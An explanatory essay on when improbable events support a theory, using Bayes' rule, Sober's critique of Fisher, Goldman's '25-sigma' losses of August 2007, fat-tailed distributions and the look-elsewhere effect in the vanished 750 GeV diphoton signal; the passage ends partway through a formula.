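# Whether an improbable run of failures can confirm a theory that explains it

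## What it takes for an improbable event to support a theory

The Higgs particle is part of the standard account of why other elementary particles have mass, and producing it takes a very large machine. The United States began building one, the Superconducting Super Collider, but Congress cancelled it with a quarter of the tunnel built. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built another, the Large Hadron Collider. Before it had run, the physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proposed an experiment to test whether the future influences the past, in *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider* (2007). On their theory, histories of the world that contain many Higgs particles are improbable, so machines that make them tend to fail. Nielsen summarized this in an e-mail, reprinted in Physics Today's *Does the Higgs boson not want to be found?* (2009),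 as "all Higgs producing machines shall have bad luck". CERN sent the first beams through its collider in September 2008. That autumn, MIT News reported, a connection between two magnets failed, causing an explosion that delayed the project by a year. Does an accident like that support the theory, and if so, by how much?

A breakdown of the collider raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether it counts against the engineers' understanding of the machine, which made a breakdown improbable. The second is whether it counts in favor of Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory, which made one likely. Without further argument, we can't infer that the ordinary view is wrong because it made the breakdown nearly impossible. Nor can we infer that Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory is right because the ordinary view is wrong and their theory made the breakdown likely.

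### Likelihoods and odds

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the one. This is the product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The upright bar reads "given". We can replace P(B | A) with P(B), and so multiply P(A) by P(B), only if A and B are independent, meaning that A makes no difference to the probability of B. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, illustrates the independent case with a seventeenth-century gambler's puzzle about why a player who throws two dice 24 times has less than an even chance of a double six. Each die has a 1/6 probability of showing a six whatever the other shows, so the probability of a double six is 1/36 and the probability of not getting one is 35/36. The throws are also independent of each other, so the probability of 24 throws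 without a double six is (35/36)^24, or about 0.509.

If the dice are glued together so that they always show the same number, the chance of a double six is one in six, not 1/36. With ten dice glued this way, multiplying would give a chance of about one in 60 million for ten sixes, when the true chance is still one in six. The results of any single die would not reveal the mistake, because each die still shows a six one time in six.

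The product rule leads directly to a rule for weighing evidence. Let E be the event, T the theory in question, and C the chance hypothesis: that E came about through ordinary causes, with nothing arranging it. One can write the probability that T is true and E happens in two ways, starting from T or starting from E, and the two must agree:

P(T) × P(E | T) = P(E) × P(T | E)

The same equation holds with C in place of T. Divide the first by the second, and P(E) drops out:

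P(T | E) / P(C | E) = [P(T) / P(C)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | C)]

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. P(T) is the theory's prior, its probability before we take the evidence into account, and P(T | E) is its posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E | T) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. In everyday English, "likelihood" could also mean the probability of the theory, a different quantity that often has a very different value. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. The odds between the two hypotheses after the event equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

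Suppose a theory gives an event a probability of 1%, and the chance hypothesis gives it 0.01%. If the event happens, it favors the theory by a likelihood ratio of 100, so it shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction even though the theory made it improbable. But a ratio of 100 isn't always enough to establish a theory. If the odds of the theory against chance were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they are now 1 to 10, and the theory is still probably false.

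Since no likelihood can exceed 1, the rule also implies that an event with probability q on the chance hypothesis can multiply the odds of any rival by at most 1/q. For illustration, suppose that one new collider in ten breaks down early for ordinary reasons. An early breakdown can then multiply the odds of a theory of bad luck by at most ten, even if that theory made the breakdown certain. Nielsen and Ninomiya (2008), in *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal*, call their own model "extremely unlikely to be true". If its prior probability is one in a million, a tenfold gain raises it to about one in a hundred thousand.

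One can use the ratio without assuming any prior. Under what philosophers call the law of likelihood, evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable on the first than on the second. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) traces the law to Ian Hacking in 1965. The law covers only which hypothesis the evidence favours, and one also needs the priors to decide which hypothesis to believe.

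### Low probability and Fisher's disjunction

An event can thus strengthen a theory that gave it a low probability. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober traces the intuition against this to a false analogy with logic. If X implies Y and Y is false, then X is false. But it is invalid to argue that if X makes Y very probable and Y is false, then X is very probably false. For example, if a deck is normal and the draw is random, the probability of not drawing the seven of hearts is 51/52, yet drawing that card is no reason to conclude that the deck is probably rigged.

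Sober uses a roulette wheel to answer the objection that 1 in 52 is not improbable enough. Suppose that a theory gives double zero a probability of 1/38, and that double zero comes up 100 times in 3,800 spins, exactly as often as expected. The spins are independent, so the probability of that exact sequence under the theory is (1/38)¹⁰⁰ × (37/38)³⁷⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²⁰⁰. Yet the results could hardly fit the theory better. They favour it by more than 80 trillion to one over a rival on which double zero comes up twice as often, one spin in 19. Any theory that gets a great many uncertain outcomes right will give a minute probability to all of them together.

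So no level of improbability is enough on its own to rule out a theory. The biologist Richard Dawkins once proposed such a limit for theories of the origin of life. He would reject a theory that gave life less than one chance in the number of suitable planets, which he took to be at most 100 billion billion (10²⁰). Sober objects that the number of planets is relevant to the chance of life on an average planet, and the Earth may not be average. A simpler objection is that the limit can rule out a theory the evidence favours. If one theory gives life on Earth one chance in 10²¹ and its only competitor gives it one in 10²⁵, Dawkins's limit rules out both, even though the evidence favours the first by ten thousand to one.

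An event that is improbable on a theory need not lower the theory's probability even slightly, and can raise it. Sober shows this with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A man owns two urns. In the first, 2% of the balls are white, and in the second, only 0.0001% are. His valet brings him one of the urns, and he draws a white ball. This draw had a probability of only 2% if the urn was the first one, but it multiplies the odds in favor of that urn by 20,000, because a white ball was far less probable from the second.

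The best-known opponent of this view is the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose significance tests became standard in science. His tests need only one hypothesis. The experimenter calculates the p-value, which is the probability, on the chance hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Fisher held that if the p-value is very small, the experimenter faces a "simple disjunction": either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred, or the hypothesis is not true. The second option is very tempting because people don't like to rest a conclusion on exceptional luck.

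Sober accepts the disjunction but denies that it amounts to evidence. If a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times, every exact sequence of heads and tails has the same tiny probability, ½ to the power of 1,000. So whatever sequence turns up, either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred or the coin is not fair. If that were evidence against fairness, every possible outcome would be, and we could reject the coin as unfair without tossing it. The outcome can be evidence when fairness is compared with a rival hypothesis. For example, a sequence with far more tails than heads favours fairness over a strong bias towards heads, but it favours a strong bias towards tails over fairness.

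Defenders of Fisher can fairly reply that a p-value covers all results at least as extreme as the one observed, and a sequence with about 500 heads is not extreme. But whether a result is extreme depends on what is counted. Suppose twenty tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. There are ten heads, the most likely number, so a test that counts heads gives a p-value of 1. There are also nineteen switches between heads and tails, and only two of the 1,048,576 possible sequences have that many. The hypothesis that the coin is fair doesn't determine which to count. The experimenter chooses by having in mind some way the coin might be unfair, which is a rival hypothesis even if nobody has written it down. This probably explains why significance tests work well enough in a laboratory, where plausible rivals are always available. They are weakest when applied to a supposed miracle, because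 the rival hypothesis is exactly what is in doubt.

Statisticians still disagree about whether a low p-value alone justifies rejecting a hypothesis. *A fuzzy take on the logical issues of statistical hypothesis testing* (2021) calls such rejection fallacious, and notes that Fisher himself came to propose using likelihood where probability is not available. *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing* (2023) defends the older reading, on which a test keeps the force of the logical argument even though its premises are merely probable. Sober shows that this reading needs an extra premise to be valid, namely that the prior probability of the hypothesis is no greater than the overall probability of the evidence. The premise fails in the deck of cards example. Someone 99% sure that the deck is normal should have given the seven of hearts a probability of at most 3%, so the prior is more than thirty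 times too high. Finding the overall probability of the evidence also requires knowing how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false, so the test still depends on a rival hypothesis, which the extra premise was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A demon for every sequence

If evidence has to be comparative, it may seem that anyone can manufacture support by supplying a rival hypothesis. Suppose someone tosses a coin twenty times and writes down the result, a jumble of heads and tails. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so on the chance hypothesis this one had a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. The hypothesis that a demon with power over coins wanted exactly this sequence gives it a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1,048,576 to 1 in favour of the demon hypothesis.

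The arithmetic is correct, but the prior is wrong. The demon hypothesis was tailor-made after the tosses to make exactly the observed sequence certain. Had the coins fallen otherwise, the same person would have proposed a demon that preferred that other sequence. Before the tosses there were 1,048,576 possible demons, one for each sequence, and no reason to favour any of them. Whatever probability one gives to the existence of a sequence-loving demon must therefore be divided among all of them.

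Suppose that total is one in a million, which is generous. The demon who wants this particular jumble then starts with a probability of about one in a trillion. The result of the tosses multiplies that probability by 1,048,576, raising it to one in a million. It also reduces every other demon's probability to zero, since each would have produced a different sequence. The total for all demons is therefore still one in a million, and the chance hypothesis is as probable as it was before the tosses.

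Let N be the number of sequences and d the prior probability of there being some demon. The odds of the right demon against chance start at (d/N) to (1 − d). The evidence multiplies them by N, so they end at d to (1 − d), which were the initial odds of there being some demon against chance. Treating "there is some demon" as a single hypothesis and averaging over the possible demons gives the same answer. The observed sequence has a probability of 1/N under that hypothesis, because only one demon in N would have wanted it. It also has a probability of 1/N under chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

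If a coin is fair, twenty heads in a row is exactly as improbable as any particular jumble of heads and tails, 1 in 1,048,576. Yet twenty heads would make almost anyone suspect the coin, because a rival hypothesis predicts them. Conjurors and cheats use two-headed coins, which existed before anyone tossed this one. Suppose one coin in 100,000 is two-headed. After twenty heads, the odds are about 10 to 1 that this is one of them. No comparable coin produces the jumble. The same reasoning applies to the hypothesis that a demon interferes with the coin. A demon is more likely to want twenty heads than any given jumble, so the prior is not spread evenly over the sequences, and twenty heads raises the probability that a demon interfered. A sequence is striking, in the sense that matters for evidence, when a hypothesis with a non-negligible prior favors it over other sequences. A jumble would be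 striking too if somebody had written it down and handed it over in a sealed envelope before the first toss.

Sober argues that we should not distinguish a jumbled sequence from twenty heads by describing the jumble more loosely, even though "a jumbled sequence" is a very probable outcome and "twenty heads" a very improbable one. Doing so would violate the principle of total evidence, which requires us to use everything we know about the event. Suppose a coin lands heads nineteen times and tails once. If we describe this only as "at least nineteen heads", its probability is 21 in 1,048,576 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin, which favours the two-headed coin by about 50,000 to 1. But a two-headed coin cannot land tails, so the full description refutes the hypothesis that the loose description, though true, strongly supports.

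Describing the evidence in full does not distort the comparison, because details that are equally probable on both hypotheses multiply both likelihoods by the same small factor, which cancels in the ratio. For the roulette wheel, the exact sequence of 3,800 spins and the total of 100 double zeros give the same ratio between the two theories, although the likelihoods differ enormously. One may therefore leave out a detail once it is clear that it cancels. But one may not compare the probability of the exact sequence on the demon hypothesis with the probability of a vaguer description on the chance hypothesis, or the reverse.

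Sober's own target is the argument for intelligent design in biology, which resembles the demon explanation. Its advocates maintain that evolution makes the detailed structure of the vertebrate eye very improbable. Even if that were so, they would also need to show how probable that structure is if a designer made the eye. They can make it certain by assuming that the designer intended exactly this structure. But a defender of evolution can likewise assume that natural selection gave the eye precisely these features, and then the two likelihoods are equal and the structure favors neither hypothesis. A fair assessment would average the probability that each possible designer would have produced this eye, weighted by how probable that designer is. Sober thinks nobody can do this even approximately. He asks instead for information about the designer's goals and abilities that does not come from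 the eye itself.

When MIT News asked an MIT physicist about the theory, he made much the same complaint about the Higgs machines, arguing that one could equally well say that nature abhors the Chicago Cubs. The Cubs, a baseball team, had then gone a hundred years without a championship. A law of nature against them would make that record very likely, but it would have to share its prior probability with laws against every other team and any other enterprise that might have failed as steadily. Whether the comparison is fair to Nielsen and Ninomiya depends on whether their theory singled out Higgs machines for reasons unrelated to any machine's failure.

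### Explaining an event and being supported by it

If the demon who wanted the jumble existed, he would completely explain why the coins fell as they did. But this doesn't support the claim that he exists, which suggests that explanation and support are different things. Philosophers of science spent much of the last century on how an explanation relates to the probability of what it explains, and their favourite example was a disease.

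Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, required every acceptable explanation of an event to show that it was to be expected, if not with certainty then at least with reasonable probability. Michael Scriven offered paresis, a late form of syphilis that has no other cause, as a counterexample. When a patient develops paresis, a doctor explains it by pointing to the earlier infection. Yet most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis. Salmon puts the share who do at about 25%, but it may be much smaller. Mattauchek and Pilcz, whose figures appear in *Selections and Abstracts*, followed 4,134 Austrian army officers infected between 1880 and 1900 and counted 198 cases, just under 5%. On either figure, a doctor who knew of the infection should have predicted that paresis would not follow. Scriven concluded that the explanation is good even though it does not make the event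 probable.

Hempel was not persuaded, because a necessary condition for an event does not by itself explain the event. Otherwise one could explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by observing that he had bought a ticket. But Salmon found the paresis case "quite telling" against the demand for high probability, at least where the laws involved are statistical. His own account of explanation, set out in 1971, drops the demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he reasoned that when a process is truly a matter of chance, we understand its rare outcomes as well as its common ones, because in both cases there is nothing further to know. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, points to an ambiguity underlying the dispute. A good explanation might have to raise the probability of the event, or it might have to make that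 probability high, and something can do either without the other. Syphilis raises the probability of paresis from zero to 5% or 25%, which is still low.

Whether the event supports the theory doesn't depend on who was right. Suppose a doctor who doesn't know a patient's history finds paresis. The probability of this finding was perhaps 5% if the patient had syphilis and zero otherwise, so the patient had syphilis. That conclusion is as firm as any in medicine, even though paresis was improbable under the hypothesis. Likewise, the man's sweepstakes win establishes beyond doubt that he had a ticket, whether or not the ticket explains the win. Since 95% of infected people stay free of paresis, its absence is only weak evidence against syphilis, multiplying the odds of syphilis by 0.95.

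An event can also support a hypothesis that does not explain it. A sharp fall in the barometer is excellent evidence of a coming storm because such falls are much more common before storms than at other times. But the storm does not explain the fall. As Salmon notes, a drop in atmospheric pressure explains both. The demon hypothesis, by contrast, perfectly explains an event that gives it no support. We therefore learn very little about whether a theory is true from the fact that it would explain an improbable event.

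Nielsen and Ninomiya give an example that counts against their own case. Before a concert, hundreds of people leave their homes and converge on one hall because the organisers planned the concert and announced it, and the audience read the announcement. A theory with influence from the future could also account for the gathering, which looks as if the later event were drawing people there. On such a theory, histories with full concert halls are more probable, so people move beforehand in ways that fill the hall. Nielsen and Ninomiya write that if there were no better explanation, one might have to accept such gatherings as evidence for a theory like theirs. The crowd is overwhelming evidence for influence from the future over the hypothesis that people wander about a city at random, but no evidence for it over the hypothesis that they had read the announcement.

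## The trading losses of August 2007 that a bank's model called nearly impossible

Nielsen and Ninomiya published their theory before CERN had run its collider, so the ordinary view already had a rival when the accident happened. Often there is no rival theory, only an accepted model and an event that should almost never happen if the model is right.

Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost at least 30% of its value in the week of 6 August 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall St. humbled by hedge funds*. The fund used computer programs to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against. The following Monday, Goldman announced $3 billion of new capital for it. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the Financial Times that the bank had been "seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

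A standard deviation, or sigma, measures how far a quantity usually strays from its average. Here it measures how much prices or profits usually swing from one day to the next. Viniar did not say what had moved by 25 times that amount. In *One Question for David Viniar*, the financial blogger Felix Salmon (2007) complained that markets had been volatile but not that volatile, and asked what had moved so far. If it was the fund itself, and three such days produced the 30% loss, the bank must have put the fund's usual daily swing at only about 0.4%.

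Outsiders could not see the fund's records, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worst the day before and bets against those that did best. In 2006 its daily returns had a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.52%. From 7 to 9 August 2007 it lost 6.85%, a 7.6-sigma loss for a three-day period. On 10 August it gained 5.92%, or 11.4 sigma. These moves are well below 25 sigma, but they are still far too large for the usual model of market risk.

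### The probability of a 25-sigma day

That model is the normal distribution, or bell curve. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how often large losses should occur under it. A loss of 2 sigma or more should occur on one trading day in 44. A 5-sigma loss should occur about once in 14,000 years, and an 8-sigma loss about once in six trillion years, far longer than the age of the universe. The probability of a 25-sigma loss on any day is about 3.06 × 10⁻¹³⁸, or about once every 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years at 250 trading days a year. Commentators at the time had said such a loss should happen once in 100,000 years.

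The standard formula for the tail of a normal distribution confirms the figure for a single day. To get the probability of two such days in a row, Dowd and colleagues squared a percentage without first dividing it by 100. The product should be 9.3 × 10⁻²⁷⁶, ten thousand times smaller than the one they printed. Multiplying also assumes that the two days are independent, which matters much more than the arithmetic error.

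### A rival with fatter tails

Student's t distribution has the same general shape as the normal but fatter tails, meaning that extreme values are less rare. A number called its degrees of freedom determines how fat they are, with lower numbers giving fatter tails. With 3 degrees of freedom its standard deviation is √3, so one has to rescale it for a fair comparison. Once its standard deviation matches that of the normal, the probability of a loss of at least k sigma is

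(1/π) × [arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)]

For large k this is close to 2/(3πk³), so a loss twice as large is about eight times rarer. Under the normal distribution, a 20-sigma loss is about 10⁶⁵ times rarer than a 10-sigma loss.

| Loss of at least | Chance per day, normal | Chance per day, Student's t | Likelihood ratio, t over normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 | 0.9 |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 | 5,600 |
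| 10 sigma | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 4,800 | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 25 sigma | 1 in 3.3 × 10¹³⁷ | 1 in 73,800 | 4.4 × 10¹³² |

Under the t distribution, a 25-sigma day should occur about once in 295 years, so a long-lived bank might see one. The likelihood ratio is so large that the priors hardly matter. Even someone who had given the t distribution only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ should, after a single 25-sigma day, favour it over the normal distribution by more than 10³² to 1. Using the exact size of the loss instead of "at least 25 sigma" lowers the likelihood ratio to about 2 × 10¹³⁰, which does not change the conclusion.

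Dowd and colleagues dismiss fat tails as "true but irrelevant". They ask what it would matter if the true probability were 10⁻³⁶ instead of 10⁻¹³⁶, and invite anyone who disagrees to do the calculation, which gives about 10⁻⁵ for a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Fat tails can therefore make an event that nobody would otherwise ever see likely enough that a bank should plan for it.

The collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 had already prompted the same argument, and at least two of the fund's partners called its losses a 10-sigma event. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares the normal distribution with a t distribution with only 2 degrees of freedom, under which a loss that large has a probability of 1 in 203. Someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal distribution should, after such a loss, give it a probability of about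 2 in 10¹⁵. Only someone who began with a probability of exactly 1 could still believe in it. Taleb uses the term "Wittgenstein's ruler" for the idea that if you measure a table with a ruler you have reason to doubt, you may be learning about the ruler.

The losses counted against the bank's model because the t distribution made them far more probable, not because their probability under the bank's model was about 10⁻¹³⁸. Suppose the only rival had been another normal distribution with a standard deviation 10% smaller. The same loss would then be a 27.8-sigma event under the rival, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷⁰, and would favour the bank's model by nearly 10³² to 1. If every available rival were worse than the bank's model in this way, the losses would be a reason to keep the model, however improbable they looked.

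Statisticians had been fitting t distributions to share prices since the 1970s, so fat tails were not invented to explain August 2007, as the demon was invented to explain a particular jumble of heads and tails. They also had good historical reason to use them. Haldane (2009), in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, measured the three worst months on record for British share prices against the swings of the calm decade before the crisis. Two months of the South Sea crash of 1720 came out at 12.7 and 6.9 sigma, and October 1987 at 6.5. Anyone who had checked the normal model against those months would have rejected it before Goldman's fund lost anything.

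Some repairs to the normal model do resemble the demon. Taleb recalls that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot used to criticise economists for keeping the normal distribution and adding sudden jumps to explain whatever it had missed. One can always fit a jump to a crash after it has happened. A model with a jump on 7 August 2007 makes that day's losses likely, but the prior probability has to be split between that model and those that put the jump on any other day. A t distribution doesn't specify a date, and one can estimate its tails from earlier losses.

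### Error in the model

Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, offered a simpler explanation than luck for Viniar's remark, which was that "the model was wrong". A general argument supports him. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of some event X, the result is really the probability of X given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Call that condition A. The full probability is

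P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds about one in a million to the total risk, compared with about one in a billion from the case where the report is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the report was flawed.

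The hypothesis that the model is wrong gives the losses a probability only once someone specifies how it might be wrong and how probable the losses would then be, because a model can also be wrong by making large losses too common. In Goldman's case a wild guess is enough. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and a loss of this size has a probability of only one in a trillion even then, the product is 10⁻¹⁸. That is still more than 10¹¹⁹ times the probability of the loss on the bank's model. There would be no such margin for a collider's early breakdown if one in ten new machines breaks down anyway.

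A result that is nearly impossible by chance can also tempt people towards a more exciting explanation than error. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, from his probability textbook. In the 1940s a parapsychologist, Samuel Soal, tested whether Gloria Stewart could guess which of five cards another person had picked. By chance, she would have been right about 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal reported 9,410 correct guesses, 25.8 standard deviations above that. *miracles and why not to believe them*, a discussion of Jaynes's argument, gives the probability of that score by chance as 3.15 × 10⁻¹³⁹.

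If chance and telepathy were the only possibilities, Jaynes writes, the result would make telepathy practically certain. But recording errors, a hidden mirror, selective reporting and fraud could all produce the same score about as easily, and he considers each of them more probable beforehand than telepathy. They therefore remain more probable after the result. An even higher score would be stronger evidence against chance, but Jaynes would still attribute it to error or deception. Similarly, a collider accident that was very improbable by every engineering estimate would be much more likely to reflect a bad estimate than influence from the future.

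Jaynes's example also shows that a model can be fine for ordinary results but useless for extreme ones. Chance makes card-guessing scores closely follow a normal distribution near the average, but at 25.8 sigma the normal approximation exaggerates the evidence against chance by a factor of more than 100 million. Goldman had even less basis for relying on a normal model. The table shows that the normal and t distributions give nearly the same probability for 2-sigma losses, so years of quiet trading could have fitted the normal model well without testing its predictions about extreme losses.

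### What the defence has to assume

The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007) printed extracts from Goldman's report on that week. In the report, Goldman called the events "completely unprecedented" and said nobody could have forecast their scale. It blamed investors selling to reduce their debts, not news about the companies whose shares it held, and expected its methods to keep working under normal conditions.

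Some evidence supports this. Euromoney's *Goldman rescues Goldman* reported that the fund's strategy had risen 16% by the end of the quarter. Khandani and Lo also suspect that a large fund or trading desk was forced to sell its holdings quickly. In their account, which they call tentative, other funds held much the same shares, so they lost money too and deepened the losses by selling in turn. Once the selling stopped, prices partly recovered.

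But Goldman used one model to choose shares and another to estimate how much it could lose. The recovery is evidence that the share-picking model was sound, but it doesn't support the risk model, and the rebound on 10 August is further evidence against it. A gain of 11.4 sigma has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ under the normal distribution and 1 in 7,000 under the t distribution.

Dowd and colleagues concede that it is always possible that the risk model was sound and the losses were bad luck. But after one 25-sigma day, someone could find this more probable than the t distribution only if they had given the t distribution less than one chance in 4 × 10¹³² beforehand. They would also need similar confidence that nobody had estimated sigma wrongly, made a programming mistake or misreported the figure. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a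 mistake in a single simple calculation.

A more modest defence is that the normal model holds on ordinary days. This is plausible, but it means that the model does not hold overall. If prices follow one normal distribution on most days and another with a much larger sigma on a few, their overall distribution has fat tails. Viniar seems to have accepted that the model needed changing. Dowd and colleagues quote him as saying that the experience "makes you reassess how big the extreme moves can be".

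### Several days in a row

Viniar spoke of several such days, which are very improbable under the t distribution too. If days are independent, its probability for three 25-sigma losses in a row is about 1 in 400 trillion, or once in 1.6 trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. The t distribution is still vastly better than the normal model, but there is a better alternative.

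Market turbulence tends to persist, so a wild day makes another more likely. Suppose that one trading day in 10,000 is turbulent, with a sigma 25 times the usual one, and that a turbulent day has an 80% chance of being followed by another. On a turbulent day, a loss of at least 25 ordinary sigma is only a loss of at least 1 sigma, which has a probability of 16%. The chance of such a loss on a random day is then 1 in 63,000, much the same as on the t distribution. But after one such loss, the chance of another the next day is about one in eight. The probability of three in a row is about 1 in 3.9 million. If turbulent days were just as common but occurred independently, it would be 1 in 250 trillion.

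The first day therefore hardly distinguishes between persistent turbulence and independent days with fat tails. Each further day favours persistence by more than 9,000 to 1. As with the glued dice, studying days one at a time would never reveal the connection between them. Khandani and Lo similarly conclude from Viniar's remark that either returns have extraordinarily fat tails, or their standard deviation changes over time and occasionally spikes. The forced sale they propose would explain why it spiked and stayed high for several days.

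Earlier crashes show the same tendency. *Critical Market Crashes* examines the 14 largest uninterrupted falls in the Dow Jones index of American shares in the twentieth century. Nine lasted four days or more, and only three ended within two days. In October 1987 the index fell by 3.8%, 2.4% and 4.6% on successive trading days before losing 22.6% on the fourth. The count is consistent with persistence but doesn't prove it, because longer runs have more time to build up large losses even if the days are independent.

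Eight months earlier, Goldman had taken a run of losses as a warning. Viniar described the episode in The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009). In December 2006 the bank's mortgage business lost a little money ten days in a row. If each day independently had an even chance of a loss, the probability of ten in a row would have been 1 in 1,024. Goldman called a meeting of about 15 people to find out what was wrong.

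## The 750 GeV signal that vanished, and the look-elsewhere effect

Goldman's ten losing days in a row had a probability of 1 in 1,024 only if someone had picked the business and the ten days in advance. A business with an even chance of a loss each day has about an 11% chance of such a run over a 250-day year. In a bank with ten independent businesses like this, the chance that at least one has such a run is about 70%. Particle physicists use the term "look-elsewhere effect" for the fact that a striking result is more likely to turn up somewhere when it could have turned up in many places. In December 2015, this effect was the main reason to doubt what looked like a new particle.

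### The excess of photon pairs

ATLAS and CMS are two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, run by separate teams. Both teams were looking for heavy particles that decay into two photons. Physicists can use the energies and directions of two photons to calculate the mass of the particle that would have produced them. Ordinary processes also produce photon pairs, and a plot of the number of pairs at each calculated mass is a smooth, falling curve. A new particle would add a bump to the curve at its own mass.

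Both teams found a bump near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs. (A GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton.) The ATLAS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*, expected only about seven photon pairs from ordinary processes between 720 and 780 GeV. Its excess reached 3.9 sigma, assuming the particle's mass was spread over about 45 GeV, as the masses of short-lived particles are. CMS at first had 2.6 sigma. By March 2016, according to the blog Of Particular Significance, an improved analysis and added data from 2012 had raised this to 3.4 sigma.

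These are local significances, based on the probability that ordinary processes would produce so large an excess at the one mass where it appeared. The global significance is based on the probability of an excess at least that significant anywhere in the search. For ATLAS it was 2.1 sigma. In *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions*, the CMS Collaboration (2016) reported a global significance of 1.6 sigma for its combined data and said that more data were needed. CERN was also cautious, pointing out in its statement of 16 December, included in Nikhef's *Update on ATLAS and CMS latest results* (2015), that the same analyses of the collider's first run had shown no sizeable excess.

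Many theorists were less cautious. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the joint global significance of the two experiments above 3 sigma and called it "strong evidence for new physics". By the following summer, theorists had written about 500 papers to explain the bump. The blog Resonaances (2016) attributed this partly to the bump's local significance, which rose to 4.4 sigma in the combination of all available data from both experiments.

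On 5 August 2016 the two teams told a conference in Chicago that the bump had gone (Commissariat, 2016, *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*). They now had nearly five times as much data. According to Scientific American's *Hope for a New Particle Fizzles at the LHC*, the ATLAS excess was only 2 sigma in the full data set. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) reports no excess near 750 GeV in the new CMS data. The largest bump in those data was at 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 sigma and a global significance below 1 sigma.

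The excess might also have come from an error in the model of ordinary photon pairs. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016), in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2*, replaced the ATLAS curve for these pairs with a more flexible one, and the local significance fell from 3.9 to 2 sigma. They argued that the ATLAS curve followed the many pairs at low masses so closely that it fitted the few near 750 GeV poorly. ATLAS had tested whether it needed a more flexible curve to fit its data and found that it did not. A curve that was too low near 750 GeV would probably have produced an excess in the 2016 data as well, so chance is the better explanation.

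### When the places are separate

Suppose a search covers N separate places, and p is the probability that chance alone produces an excess of a given size at any one of them. The probability that a particular place has no such excess is 1 − p. If the places are independent, the product rule gives (1 − p)^N for the probability that none of them does. The probability of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

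When Np is small, this is very close to Np, so the trials factor (the global p-value divided by the local one) is about N.

The particle physicist Tommaso Dorigo gives the example on Science 2.0 of a histogram with 50 bins, each expected to hold about 100 events, in which one bin has 140. The standard deviation of such a count is the square root of 100, or 10, so this is a 4-sigma excess. Dorigo puts its probability at one in 25,000 for a bin chosen beforehand, which gives a 0.2% chance of such an excess in at least one of the 50 bins. The exact probability for one bin is nearer one in 11,000, because counts of this kind have a slightly fatter upper tail than the normal distribution, and the chance across all 50 bins is then about 0.5%.

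The correction matters less for very strong signals. Algeri, van Dyk and colleagues (2016), in *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect*, calculate that 50 independent tests reduce a local significance of 5 sigma to a global 4.18. The probability of a fluctuation this strong arising by chance rises fiftyfold, but only to 1.4 in 100,000.

If the places are not independent, the global p-value can be anything up to Np. The ten glued dice have the same chance of showing a six somewhere as a single die, so the trials factor is 1.

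### When the search is continuous

Mass is continuous. A particle at 750 GeV and one at 751 GeV would produce nearly the same bump, so testing both is hardly more than one test. Testing at finer intervals can make N as large as one likes without making a false alarm much more likely. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) solved this problem with a theorem by the statistician R. B. Davies.

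For each possible mass m, they compare the likelihood of the data if there is a signal at m, with whatever strength fits best, with the likelihood if there is no signal. Let q(m) be twice the natural logarithm of that ratio. As m runs through the search range, q(m) traces a wiggly curve whose highest peak is the best candidate for a particle. The theorem limits the probability that chance alone lifts the curve above some level c:

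P(max q > c) ≤ P(χ²ₛ > c) + ⟨N(c)⟩

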